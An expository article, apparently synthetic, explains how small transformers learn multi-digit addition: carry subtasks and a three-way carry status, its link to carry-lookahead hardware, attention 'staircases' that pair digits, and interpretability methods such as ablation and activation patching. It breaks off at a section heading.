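# Digit sums, carries and cascades in small transformers trained on addition

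## The addition task, the parts of a transformer and the ways of testing them

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies today's language models. Small transformers, most of them with one to three layers, can learn to add multi-digit integers from examples. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step until its answers are correct, and nobody programs in the rule for carrying. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its outputs, have analyzed several of these small transformers to find the procedure they learned.

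Addition suits the purpose because anyone can compute the right answer to any question, and because the hard cases, carries that run through several columns, are easy to identify. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, chose addition for both reasons, because these two properties let a researcher design tests that a wrong account of the network would fail. They also warn that a trained network may use a valid method that differs from the one a person would write by hand.

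### Writing a sum from its highest digit

A typical question in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) is 54321+77779=132100. Each character is one token, the unit of text that a transformer reads and writes, so the line takes 18 tokens: five for each number being added, six for the answer, and one each for the plus and equals signs. The answer always has one more digit than the numbers being added, with a leading zero if needed (11111+22222=033333).

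Digit $n$ is the digit in the $10^n$ place, so digit 0 is the units digit. $D_n$ is digit $n$ of the first number, $D'_n$ is digit $n$ of the second, and $A_n$ is digit $n$ of the answer. In the example, $D_4$ is 5, $D'_4$ is 7, and the answer begins with $A_5 = 1$ and $A_4 = 3$. Quirke and colleagues, whose networks also subtract, put a plus or minus sign before the answer's digits and count it as one more answer token.

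A person adding on paper starts with the units and works leftwards, so each carry is known before the next column is added. A transformer that produces text from left to right has to write $A_5$ first, and $A_5$ can depend on the units column at the far end. For example, 55555+44444=099999 but 55555+44445=100000, so raising $D'_0$ from 4 to 5 changes all six digits of the answer. In Quirke and Barez's format, the network writes $A_5$ at the equals sign, one token after $D'_0$ arrives, and by then it must have accounted for any carry that runs through all five columns.

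Such questions are rare. For $A_5$ to depend on the units column, the digit pairs in columns 1 to 4 must each sum to 9. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so this happens in about one random five-digit question in 10,000. A network can therefore get nearly every random question right without any method for long carries, and 99% accuracy is very little evidence that it has one.

Changing the format makes the problem easier. Quirke and colleagues mention near-perfect adders that receive numbers with the lowest digit first. Their own networks use the order of ordinary text, with the highest digit first.

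### The parts of a transformer

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a learned table. This vector is the token's embedding. From there on, every position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each part of the network reads from the stream and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

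$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention and MLP is a small feed-forward network (a "multilayer perceptron"). The formula omits a rescaling step. Since every part only adds to the stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the contributions, and this is what makes it practical to remove one contribution and watch what happens to the answer. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for each possible token, and the network writes the token with the highest score.

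Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$ and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the stream at $t$. The weights form a grid called the attention pattern. Plots of this grid for trained adders tend to show staircases, because successive positions attend to successive digit pairs.

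Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. This matters a great deal for addition, because $D_3$ and $D'_3$ stand six tokens apart in a five-digit question and nothing can add them until a head has brought them together. The MLP does the complementary job. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

with learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, learned offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$, and a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero). It applies the same function at each position separately, so it can combine whatever the heads have delivered there but can't fetch anything from elsewhere. In a one-layer network each position gets a single round of fetching followed by a single round of combining. Researchers call one head, or one MLP layer, at one token position a node, and most claims about these circuits are claims about what particular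 nodes do. A circuit is a set of such parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out some computation.

Most of the networks here are decoder-only, like large language models. A causal mask limits every attention head, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. No position before $D'_0$ has access to the whole question, so the network can do only preparatory work there. After the network outputs $A_5$, that digit joins the input and the network runs again to produce $A_4$.

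An encoder-only network has no mask, so information can pass between all positions in both directions. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, mainly uses these networks. His input has ten tokens: three digits, a plus sign, three more digits and three equals signs. He reads the three answer digits off the three equals signs at once, so the order of writing is not an obstacle. The hundreds digit can still depend on the units, however, and this dependence must be resolved within the network's few layers. Kruthoff numbers the digits from the left, so his position 0 is digit 2, the hundreds. He also trained small decoder-only networks and reports the same division of work in them.

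### Why memorising is not enough

A network that adds five-digit numbers accurately cannot plausibly do so by storing answers, so there is reason to look for a procedure. There are $10^5 \times 10^5 = 10^{10}$ possible questions. A training run by Quirke and colleagues covers 1 to 4 million examples, at most 0.04% of that total, with a fresh batch at every step. The networks have about 10 million parameters, one for every thousand questions. Yet 29 of the 46 networks they trained got fewer than ten questions wrong in a test of a million. Quirke and Barez had made the same argument for their earlier network, which was trained on 1.8 million questions according to the main text and about 1.5 million according to the appendix.

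This rules out only that the network stores whole questions. It could still easily store the result for each of the 100 possible digit pairs in a single column. The procedure may well consist of small lookups joined together, in which case the interesting part is how the network joins them.

Kruthoff uses only the 500,500 sums with totals below 1,000, and describes his networks as overparametrised, meaning that they have more than enough capacity for a dataset of that size. The size of the dataset therefore doesn't rule out memorising, but his two-layer networks also reached perfect accuracy on sums he had kept out of training. Networks can memorise their training data when it is small and repeated. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, for example, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) trained a network on a fixed set of only 700 five-digit sums, with a penalty on large weights.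 It first memorised them and only much later learned to solve new ones, a delayed jump called grokking.

### Ways of testing what a part does

An attention plot suggests what a head might be for, but it doesn't show what the head computes from the digits it attends to, or whether the model's answer depends on the result. Researchers therefore combine attention plots with several other methods.

Ablation means replacing a node's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and recording which answers become wrong. If the tens digit becomes wrong only on questions with a carry, the node is probably involved in carrying. Ablation can show that a part is necessary on the inputs tried, but not what the part computes. It can also miss parts when several do the same job. Quirke and colleagues found heads that mattered only as a group, which their node-by-node ablations had missed. The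 replacement value also matters. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and using it can give later layers inputs outside their normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in designing an ablation, including the replacement value and the token positions, and notes that earlier studies had made them in many different combinations.

Activation patching is more targeted. For example, the units column produces no carry in 34+25 but does in 34+26. The researcher runs the network on 34+26, saves one node's output, and pastes it into a run on 34+25. If the answer changes from 059 to 069, making the tens digit one too high, as predicted, then the node's output passes information about the carry to the tens column.

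*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of pasting matters. Pasting a value from an altered question into the original tests whether the node's normal value is necessary for the right answer. Pasting the original value into the altered question tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The results can differ. If two nodes supply the same information in parallel, replacing the value of one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring either one brings back the right answer. Patching also reveals only the parts that handle what differs between the two questions, so a badly chosen pair can miss much of the circuit.

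Ordinary patching lets the pasted value affect everything downstream. Path patching confines the change to the route from one part to one later part, so it can distinguish a head that feeds the final MLP directly from one that acts through another head. The number of possible routes grows quickly, so the method takes a lot of computation, and a positive result shows that a connection matters but not how the receiving part uses it.

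Two other methods observe the network without changing it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a node's output varies most, so that a researcher can plot thousands of questions as points and colour them by, say, whether the column produces a carry. Separate clusters show that the node's output distinguishes the cases, but not that anything later in the network uses the distinction. A lack of clusters is only weak evidence that the output doesn't distinguish them, because in some of Kruthoff's networks the direction that separated carries from non-carries was not among the two along which the output varied most.

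A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors to predict a label, such as whether column 2 receives a carry. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point in the network in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Barez and colleagues warn against the common mistakes of concluding that the network uses the information because a probe succeeds, or that the information is absent because a probe fails. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing these with ablation or patching.

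Quirke and colleagues place medium-high confidence in ablation and activation patching, and medium confidence in PCA, probes and path patching. They were judging their own experiments, but the ranking is a fair guide to the rest of this literature. A claim that rests on clusters alone deserves less trust than one supported by an intervention.

### How the research developed

The work began with a side observation by Nanda and Lieberum. They were mainly studying modular addition, in which the network gives the remainder of a sum after division by 113. Each number in that task is a single token, so there are no digits or carries, and the network they reverse-engineered uses sines and cosines. They also trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary five-digit addition and plotted the loss, a measure of error, separately for each of the six answer digits. The curves differed, which suggested that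 the network learns the digits through partly separate circuits, but Nanda and Lieberum did not identify those circuits.

Quirke and Barez took up that problem in 2023 and gave the first detailed account, for a one-layer network that fails on long carries. In 2024 Kruthoff studied two-layer networks that add three-digit numbers perfectly. In the same year Quirke, Neo and Barez extended the one-layer work to deeper networks, longer numbers and subtraction. They have since revised and retitled their paper, and the current version is based on 46 networks and more causal tests. The three studies' set-ups differ enough that findings from one may not hold in another.

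| | Quirke and Barez | Kruthoff | Quirke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 1 to 3 | mostly 2 or 3 |
| Heads per layer | 3 (2 and 4 also work) | 2 in the main experiments | mostly 3 or 4 |
| Type | decoder-only | mainly encoder-only | decoder-only |
| Digits per number | 5, 10 and 15 | mainly 3, also 4 | 5 to 15 |
| Training questions | fresh batches | a fixed set, part held out | fresh batches, 60% of them enriched with hard cases |
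| Main tests | ablation, attention patterns, loss curves | zero ablation, PCA | ablation, PCA, patching, probes |

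## Splitting addition into digit-pair subtasks

To know what to look for in a trained network, Quirke and Barez broke column addition into small subtasks, most of which need only the two digits in one column. They then looked for parts of the network that matched each subtask. Later work kept this approach but renamed the subtasks and added new ones for long carries. Subtraction has corresponding subtasks for differences and borrows.

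### What one pair of digits determines

The two digits in column $n$ have a sum between 0 and 18. Base add (SA) is the last digit of that sum:

$$SA_n = (D_n + D'_n) \bmod 10.$$

Make carry (SC) records whether the pair reaches 10 without help from other columns:

$$SC_n = \left\lfloor \frac{D_n + D'_n}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so SC is 1 for sums from 10 to 18 and 0 for smaller ones.

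Sum-is-nine (MS9) picks out a single total: $MS9_n$ is 1 when $D_n + D'_n = 9$ and 0 for every other sum.

For the digits 5 and 8, SA is 3, SC is 1 and MS9 is 0. None of the three depends on a carry from the right.

SA and SC together determine the column's sum, because $D_n + D'_n = 10\,SC_n + SA_n$. Sum-is-nine adds no information, since SA is 9 only when the sum is 9 (a sum of 19 is impossible). It has its own name because a column that sums to 9 sends a carry to the left only if it receives one, which raises its sum to 10.

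Quirke and Barez built two compound subtasks from these parts. "Use carry 1" (UC1) adds the carry made by the next column to the right. "Use sum 9" (US9) handles the case where that column sums to 9 and the column to *its* right makes a carry. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, an earlier version of their addition and subtraction paper, wrote the two as a single rule: add 1 to column $n$ if

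$$SC_{n-1} = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad (MS9_{n-1} = 1 \text{ and } SC_{n-2} = 1).$$

This rule looks only two columns to the right, so it fails when a carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9. For 555+448 it gives 0003 instead of 1003. The rule correctly passes the carry from the units to the tens and hundreds, but not to the thousands.

### A three-way label for each column

The remedy is a label with three values instead of two. The carry status ST of a column is

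$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10,\\ 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8,\\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9.\end{cases}$$

A status of 1 means the column certainly sends out a carry, and 0 means it certainly doesn't, because its total is at most 9 even with an incoming carry. U stands for undecided, because the outgoing carry equals the incoming one. Quirke and colleagues assign these labels with a function they call TriCase, and in the earlier version they wrote its values as T10, T8 and T9.

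A second function, TriAdd, combines the status $X$ of a column with the status $Y$ of whatever lies to its right:

$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(1, Y) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{TriAdd}(0, Y) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{TriAdd}(U, Y) = Y.$$

Applying it all the way down to the units gives the resolved carry SV, the true carry out of column $n$:

$$SV_n = \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_n, \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_{n-1}, \ldots \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_1, ST_0)\ldots)).$$

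Each answer digit then needs one more addition:

$$A_n = (SA_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10.$$

The lowest and highest digits of the answer are exceptions. Nothing carries into the units, so $A_0 = SA_0$. The leading digit has no digit pair of its own, so for five-digit numbers $A_5 = SV_4$.

The units column also complicates the definition of ST. If its digits sum to 9, $ST_0$ must be 0 rather than U, because there is no lower column to produce a carry. Quirke and colleagues' printed definition has a clause for $n = 0$, which makes sense only if it is limited to this case. If it covered every units pair, 5+8 and 5+3 would get the same status and carries would be lost. Hardware designers handle this more neatly by imagining an extra column to the right of the units with a fixed status of 0, which lets the ordinary definition work for every column.

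The whole calculation for 555+448 looks like this:

| Column | Digits | Sum | SA | SC | ST | Incoming carry | SV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5, 8 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 3 |
| 1 (tens) | 5, 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | U | 1 | 1 | (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 5, 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | U | 1 | 1 | (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | | | | | 1 | | 1 |

The answer is 1003. SC is 0 in both the tens and the hundreds, but both columns produce a carry. If the question were 555+444, the units would sum to 9, $ST_0$ would be 0, and the answer would be 0999.

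The older and newer names correspond as follows.

| Subtask | Quirke and Barez, 2023 | Current name |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a pair's sum | BA | SA |
| Does the pair alone reach 10? | MC1 | SC |
| Does the pair sum to exactly 9? | MS9 | no separate name; ST = U |
| Add the carry from the next column | UC1 | the step that adds $SV_{n-1}$ |
| Pass a carry through a column that sums to 9 | US9 | TriAdd |
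| Three-way carry status | none | ST |
| True carry out of a column | none | SV |

UC1 and US9 differ somewhat from their modern counterparts. In 2023 UC1 used only a neighbour's own carry, whereas $SV_{n-1}$ includes carries from any distance. The names are also easy to confuse because the earlier version of the 2024 paper uses "US" for the simple test for a sum of 9, which Quirke and Barez had called MS9.

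### Combining columns in any order

The formula for SV starts at the units, like addition on paper. A network that writes the highest digit first might find another order more convenient, and TriAdd permits one because it is associative:

$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(\mathrm{TriAdd}(X, Y), Z) = \mathrm{TriAdd}(X, \mathrm{TriAdd}(Y, Z)).$$

This holds because both sides equal $X$ when $X$ is 0 or 1, and both equal $\mathrm{TriAdd}(Y, Z)$ when $X$ is U. So any grouping of a row of statuses gives the first entry from the left that isn't U, or U if every entry is U.

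The order of the columns still matters. $\mathrm{TriAdd}(1, 0)$ is 1, but $\mathrm{TriAdd}(0, 1)$ is 0, because a higher column with a definite status overrides every column below it.

Associativity allows a left-to-right method. It starts with the status of the highest column and, as long as the running status is U, replaces it with the status of the next column down. For 555+448 the running status is U after the hundreds, U after the tens and 1 after the units, so the leading digit is 1. For 755+448 it is 1 after the hundreds, and no lower column can change it. The method can also combine a block of columns into a single status before the digits below them have arrived.

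The TriAdd rule printed in the earlier version lacks this property. Like the rule above, it finds a carry exactly when there is one if the calculation runs from the units upwards, but it turns two neighbouring U columns into a 0. Combining the hundreds and tens of 555+448 first therefore gives 0, and the carry from the units is lost. A left-to-right method needs a rule that keeps U as U until a lower column determines whether there is a carry.

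### The same idea in digital hardware

Computer engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained a transformer to add. The simplest adding circuit passes the carry from column to column, so the last column can't be finished until all the others are. A carry-lookahead adder avoids most of this delay by first classifying every column in parallel and then combining the classifications.

Parhami (2020) defines the classes for any base $r$ in *Computer Arithmetic, Addition/Subtraction*, the lecture slides for a textbook. A column generates a carry if its digits sum to at least $r$, propagates one if they sum to exactly $r-1$, and annihilates (or kills) one if they sum to less. With $r = 10$, these are the statuses 1, U and 0. Parhami also notes that working out the carries requires only the class of each column, not the actual digits, which is the motivation for ST.

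TriAdd has a hardware counterpart too. Brent and Kung (1982), in *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, represented each column by two bits, $g$ for generate and $p$ for propagate, and combined neighbouring columns with the operator

$$(g, p) \circ (\hat g, \hat p) = (g \lor (p \land \hat g),\; p \land \hat p),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". If one writes 1 as $(1,0)$, 0 as $(0,0)$ and U as $(0,1)$, this is exactly TriAdd. Brent and Kung proved the operator associative and concluded that a circuit can evaluate the carries in any order. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* comes even closer to the transformer researchers' notation, with a single "carry status" that takes the values kill, generate and propagate, and a table for combining two neighbours.

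These adders are fast because regrouping lets a circuit combine columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of columns. By Brent and Kung's count, adding two 64-bit numbers takes 24 time units this way, compared with 127 when the carry moves one column at a time. A two-layer transformer that adds 13-digit numbers faces a similar constraint because it has too few layers to use one for each step of a carry.

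The carry rule in Quirke and colleagues' addition algorithm is at least four decades old, although they describe their left-to-right algorithms for addition and subtraction as novel. Finding evidence of the rule inside a trained network would be new. Kruthoff more loosely likens his network to a full adder, the hardware circuit that adds two bits and an incoming carry. Engineers can build a full adder from two half-adders, the first of which turns two bits into a sum bit and a carry bit, the binary versions of SA and SC.

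### What the definitions leave open

Quirke and Barez say their framework describes what any algorithm must do to add correctly. They used it "solely for analysis", not in training or in calculating the loss. Their claim is true of the completed framework with SV if it is read as a claim about answers, because every correct method must produce the digits that the formulas give. Three is also the fewest statuses that can describe how a column carries. Statuses 1 and U behave differently when no carry arrives, and 0 and U behave differently when one does, so a method that merged any two statuses would sometimes go wrong.

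But a correct method need not compute a status for each column at all. A carry enters column $n$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (D_i + D'_i)\,10^i \;\ge\; 10^n.$$

In 555+448, the last two digits give 55+48=103, which is at least 100, so a carry enters the hundreds. A network could in principle compute this weighted total and compare it with a threshold, without labelling any column 0, 1 or U. For long numbers the total would have to be very precise, because totals of 99,999 and 100,000 need different answers, but the definitions of SA, ST and SV don't exclude this method.

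Quirke and colleagues wrote their algorithm in Python and ran a million additions without an error. This checks the arithmetic, which can also be proved column by column for numbers of any length, but it doesn't show what happens inside a transformer. The definitions were not fully independent of the networks, because the researchers arrived at the three-way status after several failed hypotheses, when they noticed how little carry information their network used. They therefore needed further interventions to test the description. The arithmetic also doesn't determine which subtasks a network computes. In their later survey of trained networks, some computed SC as well as ST, although ST makes SC redundant, and others did not compute SC.

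### How rare long carries are

Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to exactly 9 (0+9, 1+8, ..., 9+0), and 45 sum to 8 or less. The two groups of 45 mirror each other because replacing each digit $d$ with $9-d$ turns a sum of $s$ into $18-s$. A column in a random question therefore has status 1 with probability 0.45, status U with probability 0.1 and status 0 with probability 0.45.

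Carries themselves are common. The units column sends one out 45% of the time. A higher column does so if its own digits reach 10, or if they sum to 9 and a carry arrives, which gives

$$P(SV_n = 1) = 0.45 + 0.1 \times P(SV_{n-1} = 1).$$

When one adds two numbers with random decimal digits, the probability of a carry is 0.45 from the units column, 0.495 from the tens, 0.4995 from the hundreds, and so on towards one half. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix (2008)* recounts John Holte's general result that half of all carries are zero in the limit, whatever the base.

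Carries rarely depend on distant columns. An incoming carry raises the chance of an outgoing one only from 0.45 to 0.55, and this difference of 0.1 shrinks tenfold with each further column. *Biorthogonal eigenvectors of the Holte carry matrix and cascade-free enumeration (2026)* proves the corresponding result for any base $N$ and any number of summands. The matrix that describes how one carry leads to the next has eigenvalues $1, N^{-1}, N^{-2}$ and so on, one for each summand. For two decimal numbers, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1/10, and 1/10 is the factor by which a carry's influence shrinks with each column.

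For a carry to start in a given column and pass through the next $k$, the starting pair must sum to at least 10 and the next $k$ pairs must each sum to 9. The probability is

$$0.45 \times 0.1^k.$$

In a five-digit question, a carry that passes through at least two columns can start in column 0, 1 or 2. These three cases exclude one another, because no column can both sum to 9 and make a carry of its own, so the total probability is $3 \times 0.0045$, or 1.35%. Similar counts show how often a method would fail on random five-digit questions if it handled carries only up to a certain distance:

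| Method | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| SA alone, no carries | 95% |
| Carries into the next column only | 17.4% |
| Also carries through one column that sums to 9 | 1.35% |
| Through up to two such columns | 0.09% |
| Through up to three | 0.0045% |
| Through up to four (the full method) | 0 |

Each extension of the method fixes fewer questions than the one before, so random training data contains fewer and fewer examples that would train a network to use the next. The third row is the two-column rule that combines UC1 and US9. Its predicted failure rate is close to that of a one-layer network that Quirke and colleagues trained to reproduce the 2023 result, which failed on 12,621 questions in a million, or 1.26%. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the network applies this rule, or even that it fails on the same questions.

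The frequencies that Quirke and colleagues published for long carries are much too high. The earlier version of their paper sorts five-digit questions into six classes, supposedly by how many columns a carry has to pass through, with frequencies of about 5%, 21%, 34%, 28%, 11% and 2%. These are the probabilities that zero, one, two, three, four or five digit pairs sum to 10 or more. Such pairs produce a carry without needing one from another column, as every pair does in 99999+99999. The current version makes the same mistake for ten-digit numbers, giving the class with the deepest cascades a frequency of about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. That is $0.45^{10}$, the chance that all ten pairs reach 10 on their own. A carry that starts in the units and passes through all nine other columns has a probability of $0.45 \times 0.1^9$, or $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

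The correction strengthens Quirke and colleagues' case for enriching the training data. A full-length carry would almost certainly not appear in four million random ten-digit questions, or in a random test of a million. To make such cases common enough to learn, the researchers changed a random subset of the digits in one of a question's two numbers so that those columns summed to 9.

Binary hardware has this problem to a lesser degree. Two random bits differ half the time, so by Parhami's count a column propagates a carry with probability 1/2, compared with 1/10 in decimal. Once a carry has started, it is therefore 625 times as likely to pass through the next four columns in binary as in decimal.

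## How attention heads line up digits of the same place value

Every subtask in the addition algorithm starts with a digit pair, so a network that uses this algorithm must first bring $D_n$ and $D'_n$ together at one position. Attention heads do this, and the pairing is easy to see in the attention patterns of many small adders.

### How a head finds a pair

Let $x_i$ be the vector in the residual stream at position $i$. A head at position $t$ gives each position it can attend to a score,

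$$s_{t,i} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys, and $d$ is the length of those vectors. To collect column $n$, the head needs high and roughly equal scores for $D_n$ and $D'_n$, and low scores for everything else. The scores shouldn't depend on the digits themselves, because the head must find the hundreds column whether it contains 5 and 4 or 0 and 0. The match therefore has to rest on position. Many transformers get this information from an extra vector added to each token's embedding. Kruthoff's networks instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

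When the scores become weights, about half the attention falls on each digit, and the head adds

$$\tfrac12\, W_O W_V\, x_{D_n} + \tfrac12\, W_O W_V\, x_{D'_n}$$

to the stream at $t$. Here $W_V$ produces the values and $W_O$ converts them back to the stream's format. Both digits have now left a trace at one position, where the MLP can work on them. As *Assign and Add* (2026) explains, $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information a head takes from a token and writes elsewhere. An attention plot displays only the weights, which depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

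A one-layer network can't add without information about position. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved in *Position Coupling* that a one-layer decoder-only transformer without this information must give the same first digit for any two questions that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. But the answers to 91+10= and 19+10=, 101 and 029, begin with different digits. The researchers calculated that such a network could answer at most 6.2% of three-digit questions and 0.13% of five-digit questions correctly.

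Their method makes the match explicit by giving $D_n$, $D'_n$ and $A_n$ the same position label. Networks trained this way on numbers of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. In a trained network with one layer and two heads, one head attended to the two digits of the column being added. The other attended to the two digits of the next column to the right and to that column's answer digit, which was already available because these networks write the units first. When a column's digits sum to 9, its answer digit shows whether it produced a carry. In 653+049=702, the tens digits sum to 9 but the answer has a 0 in the tens place, so a carry must have come in from the units and another must have gone out to the hundreds. A network that writes the highest digit first can't use this answer digit because it hasn't written it yet.

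### The double staircase

Quirke and Barez's one-layer network had no shared position labels, so it had to learn the alignment in training. They plotted its attention for 54321+77779=132100, with one row for each time step and one column for each token. From the equals sign onwards, each head's attention moves one digit pair to the right with each row. The two digits in a pair are six tokens apart, so the plot shows two parallel staircases, which they call a "double staircase".

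The network has three heads, which attend to positions one token apart. When it computes $A_3$, the leading head attends to column 1, the middle head to column 2 and the trailing head to column 3. One step later, for $A_2$, they attend to columns 0, 1 and 2. All three heads therefore attend to each middle column in turn over three successive steps, and each step has access to three neighbouring columns, exactly the window that the two-column carry rule requires. Each head performs its own subtask, and the trailing head supplies the digit sum.

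The window covers fewer columns near the units. Quirke and Barez saw this in a second one-layer network, which they trained with a different random seed and optimiser and with a plus sign before the answer. When they ablated the heads one at a time, all three affected $A_5$ to $A_2$, but only two affected $A_1$ and one affected $A_0$. Since nothing carries into the units, one head should be enough there.

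The pattern recurs in networks for 10-digit and 15-digit numbers. Each step of the staircase is still three tokens wide, even though longer numbers allow longer cascades.

The direction of the staircase also depends on the order in which the network writes the answer's digits. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) found the same one-token offset between three heads in a network trained to multiply. When the researchers trained a network to write its answers in reverse, the staircase ran from right to left.

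### Other numbers of heads

Three heads are not essential, since Quirke and Barez also trained networks with two and four heads that could add. In the two-head network, a single head attended to several digit pairs at once, which suggests that it handled more than one subtask. In the four-head network, the staircases of two heads overlapped perfectly, yet ablating either one increased the loss. Quirke and Barez infer that the two heads split one task between them, which is possible because the heads' outputs are summed. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* also found several heads performing the same function when there were more than three.

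So the pattern of one column per head partly reflects how researchers chose the number of heads. Quirke and Barez used three because that number gave the clearest separation. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports the same left-to-right pattern for addition and uses the same criterion to choose the number of heads. It also reports that networks with more than three heads add well. Even with three heads per layer, heads can share a task. In a two-layer, six-digit adder that Quirke and colleagues mapped, two heads together computed each digit sum.

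### Adding through the skip connection

A head can also pair two digits by bringing one to the other. In the first layer of Kruthoff's encoder-only networks, the position of $D_n$ attends to $D'_n$ and vice versa. These matches again form staircases. Here the attention only copies the partner's digit. The position's own digit is already in the residual stream, and the skip connection, which carries the stream past the attention block (the $h_{\ell-1}$ term in the layer formula), preserves it. After the first attention block, the position of $D_n$ therefore holds

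$$x_{D_n} + W_O W_V\, x_{D'_n}.$$

The skip connection adds the vector that an attention head copies to a position to the vector already there. When Kruthoff removed the information in the skip connection from his two-layer networks, which normally answer every question correctly, their average accuracy over six runs fell to 0.13, with a spread of 0.1. The networks clearly depend on the connection, but the test doesn't isolate the reason, because the connection also carries everything else in the stream, and losing any of it could cause errors.

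In Kruthoff's decoder-only networks, the causal mask prevents digits of the first number from attending to digits of the second. In the first layer, each $D'_n$ attends to $D_n$, and the sum forms at the position of $D'_n$. The second layer then moves the sums to the positions where the network writes the answer. Its staircases are shifted by one token because each position predicts the next token. One second-layer head fetches the current column's sum, and another, the decision head, fetches information from the columns to its right.

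### Why 2+1 still differs from 3+0

Adding two digits' vectors is not the same as adding the digits. Let $e_a$ be the vector for digit $a$. If the ten vectors were evenly spaced along a line, so that $e_a = u + a\,w$ for some fixed $u$ and $w$, then

$$e_2 + e_1 = 2u + 3w = e_3 + e_0,$$

and the sum would depend only on the total. But nothing in training forces the vectors into such an arrangement. If they point in ten unrelated directions, $e_2+e_1$ still records that the digits were 2 and 1. Kruthoff calls this a "naive" addition for that reason, and the rest of the network has to correct it.

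The amount of correction depends on how the two digits are combined. If one head reads both with equal weight, swapping them makes no difference, so the 100 ordered pairs give at most 55 different vectors. If one digit arrives through a head and the other through the skip connection, 2+1 and 1+2 can give different vectors, so there may be up to 100. Later parts of the network have to reduce these vectors to ten possible digit sums. For example, 0+3, 1+2, 4+9, 5+8 and 6+7 must all lead to an SA of 3.

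This step would still be necessary if the vectors were evenly spaced. Totals of 3 and 13 would lie far apart on the line but require the same SA, and only a nonlinear function can bring them together while keeping a total such as 8 separate. The network also can't discard the difference between 3 and 13 altogether, because the next column's answer depends on the carry.

Kruthoff's PCA plots of his one-layer networks suggest that the vector sums already have some useful order directly after the attention block. The points fall roughly into two groups, according to whether the column's digits sum to 10 or more. Within these groups, questions with the same answer digit form fairly compact clusters only in the units column. In the hundreds and tens, they are still widely scattered and overlap with questions that have other answer digits.

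### How the staircase appears during training

Kruthoff watched the staircases form in his one-layer networks, although these never reached perfect accuracy. He trained six of them on 30% of his sums, with a penalty on large weights. In each run, the loss fell and the accuracy rose abruptly as the attention for the tens and units changed into a staircase. The change could happen at different times in different heads. It also occurred in six more runs with less training data and a stronger penalty. Kruthoff calls it a phase transition and distinguishes it from the delayed jump known as grokking. In networks with more layers, the staircases appeared very early in training.

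The drop in loss makes sense if the network can't learn digit sums until the right digits meet. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this kind of dependence directly, though on a simpler task. They trained a network with one layer and one head to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17, and measured the share of attention on the correct tokens:

$$\mathrm{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}.$$

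$A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of correct pairs. The share of attention on pairs in $\Omega$ rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of the rise happened between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed.

Learning where to attend was the bottleneck in this task. Multiplying the attention on the correct tokens by 10 from the start of training made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed learning considerably. Starting a new network with the embeddings, queries and keys of a trained one removed the plateau in the loss. Starting with a trained MLP instead made little difference.

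Gopalani and Hu also trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, writing the units first. It too improved abruptly and learned to attend to matching digits, with weaker attention to the preceding ones. However, they report no such interventions for addition. It is also unclear whether Kruthoff's staircases build up gradually before they become visible. He says he checked that the change is sudden, but his published plots show the attention only at epochs 50, 200 and 400. The networks also differ because Gopalani and Hu mostly used a simplified form of attention that doesn't force the weights to be positive and sum to 1.

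### A network penalised for attending

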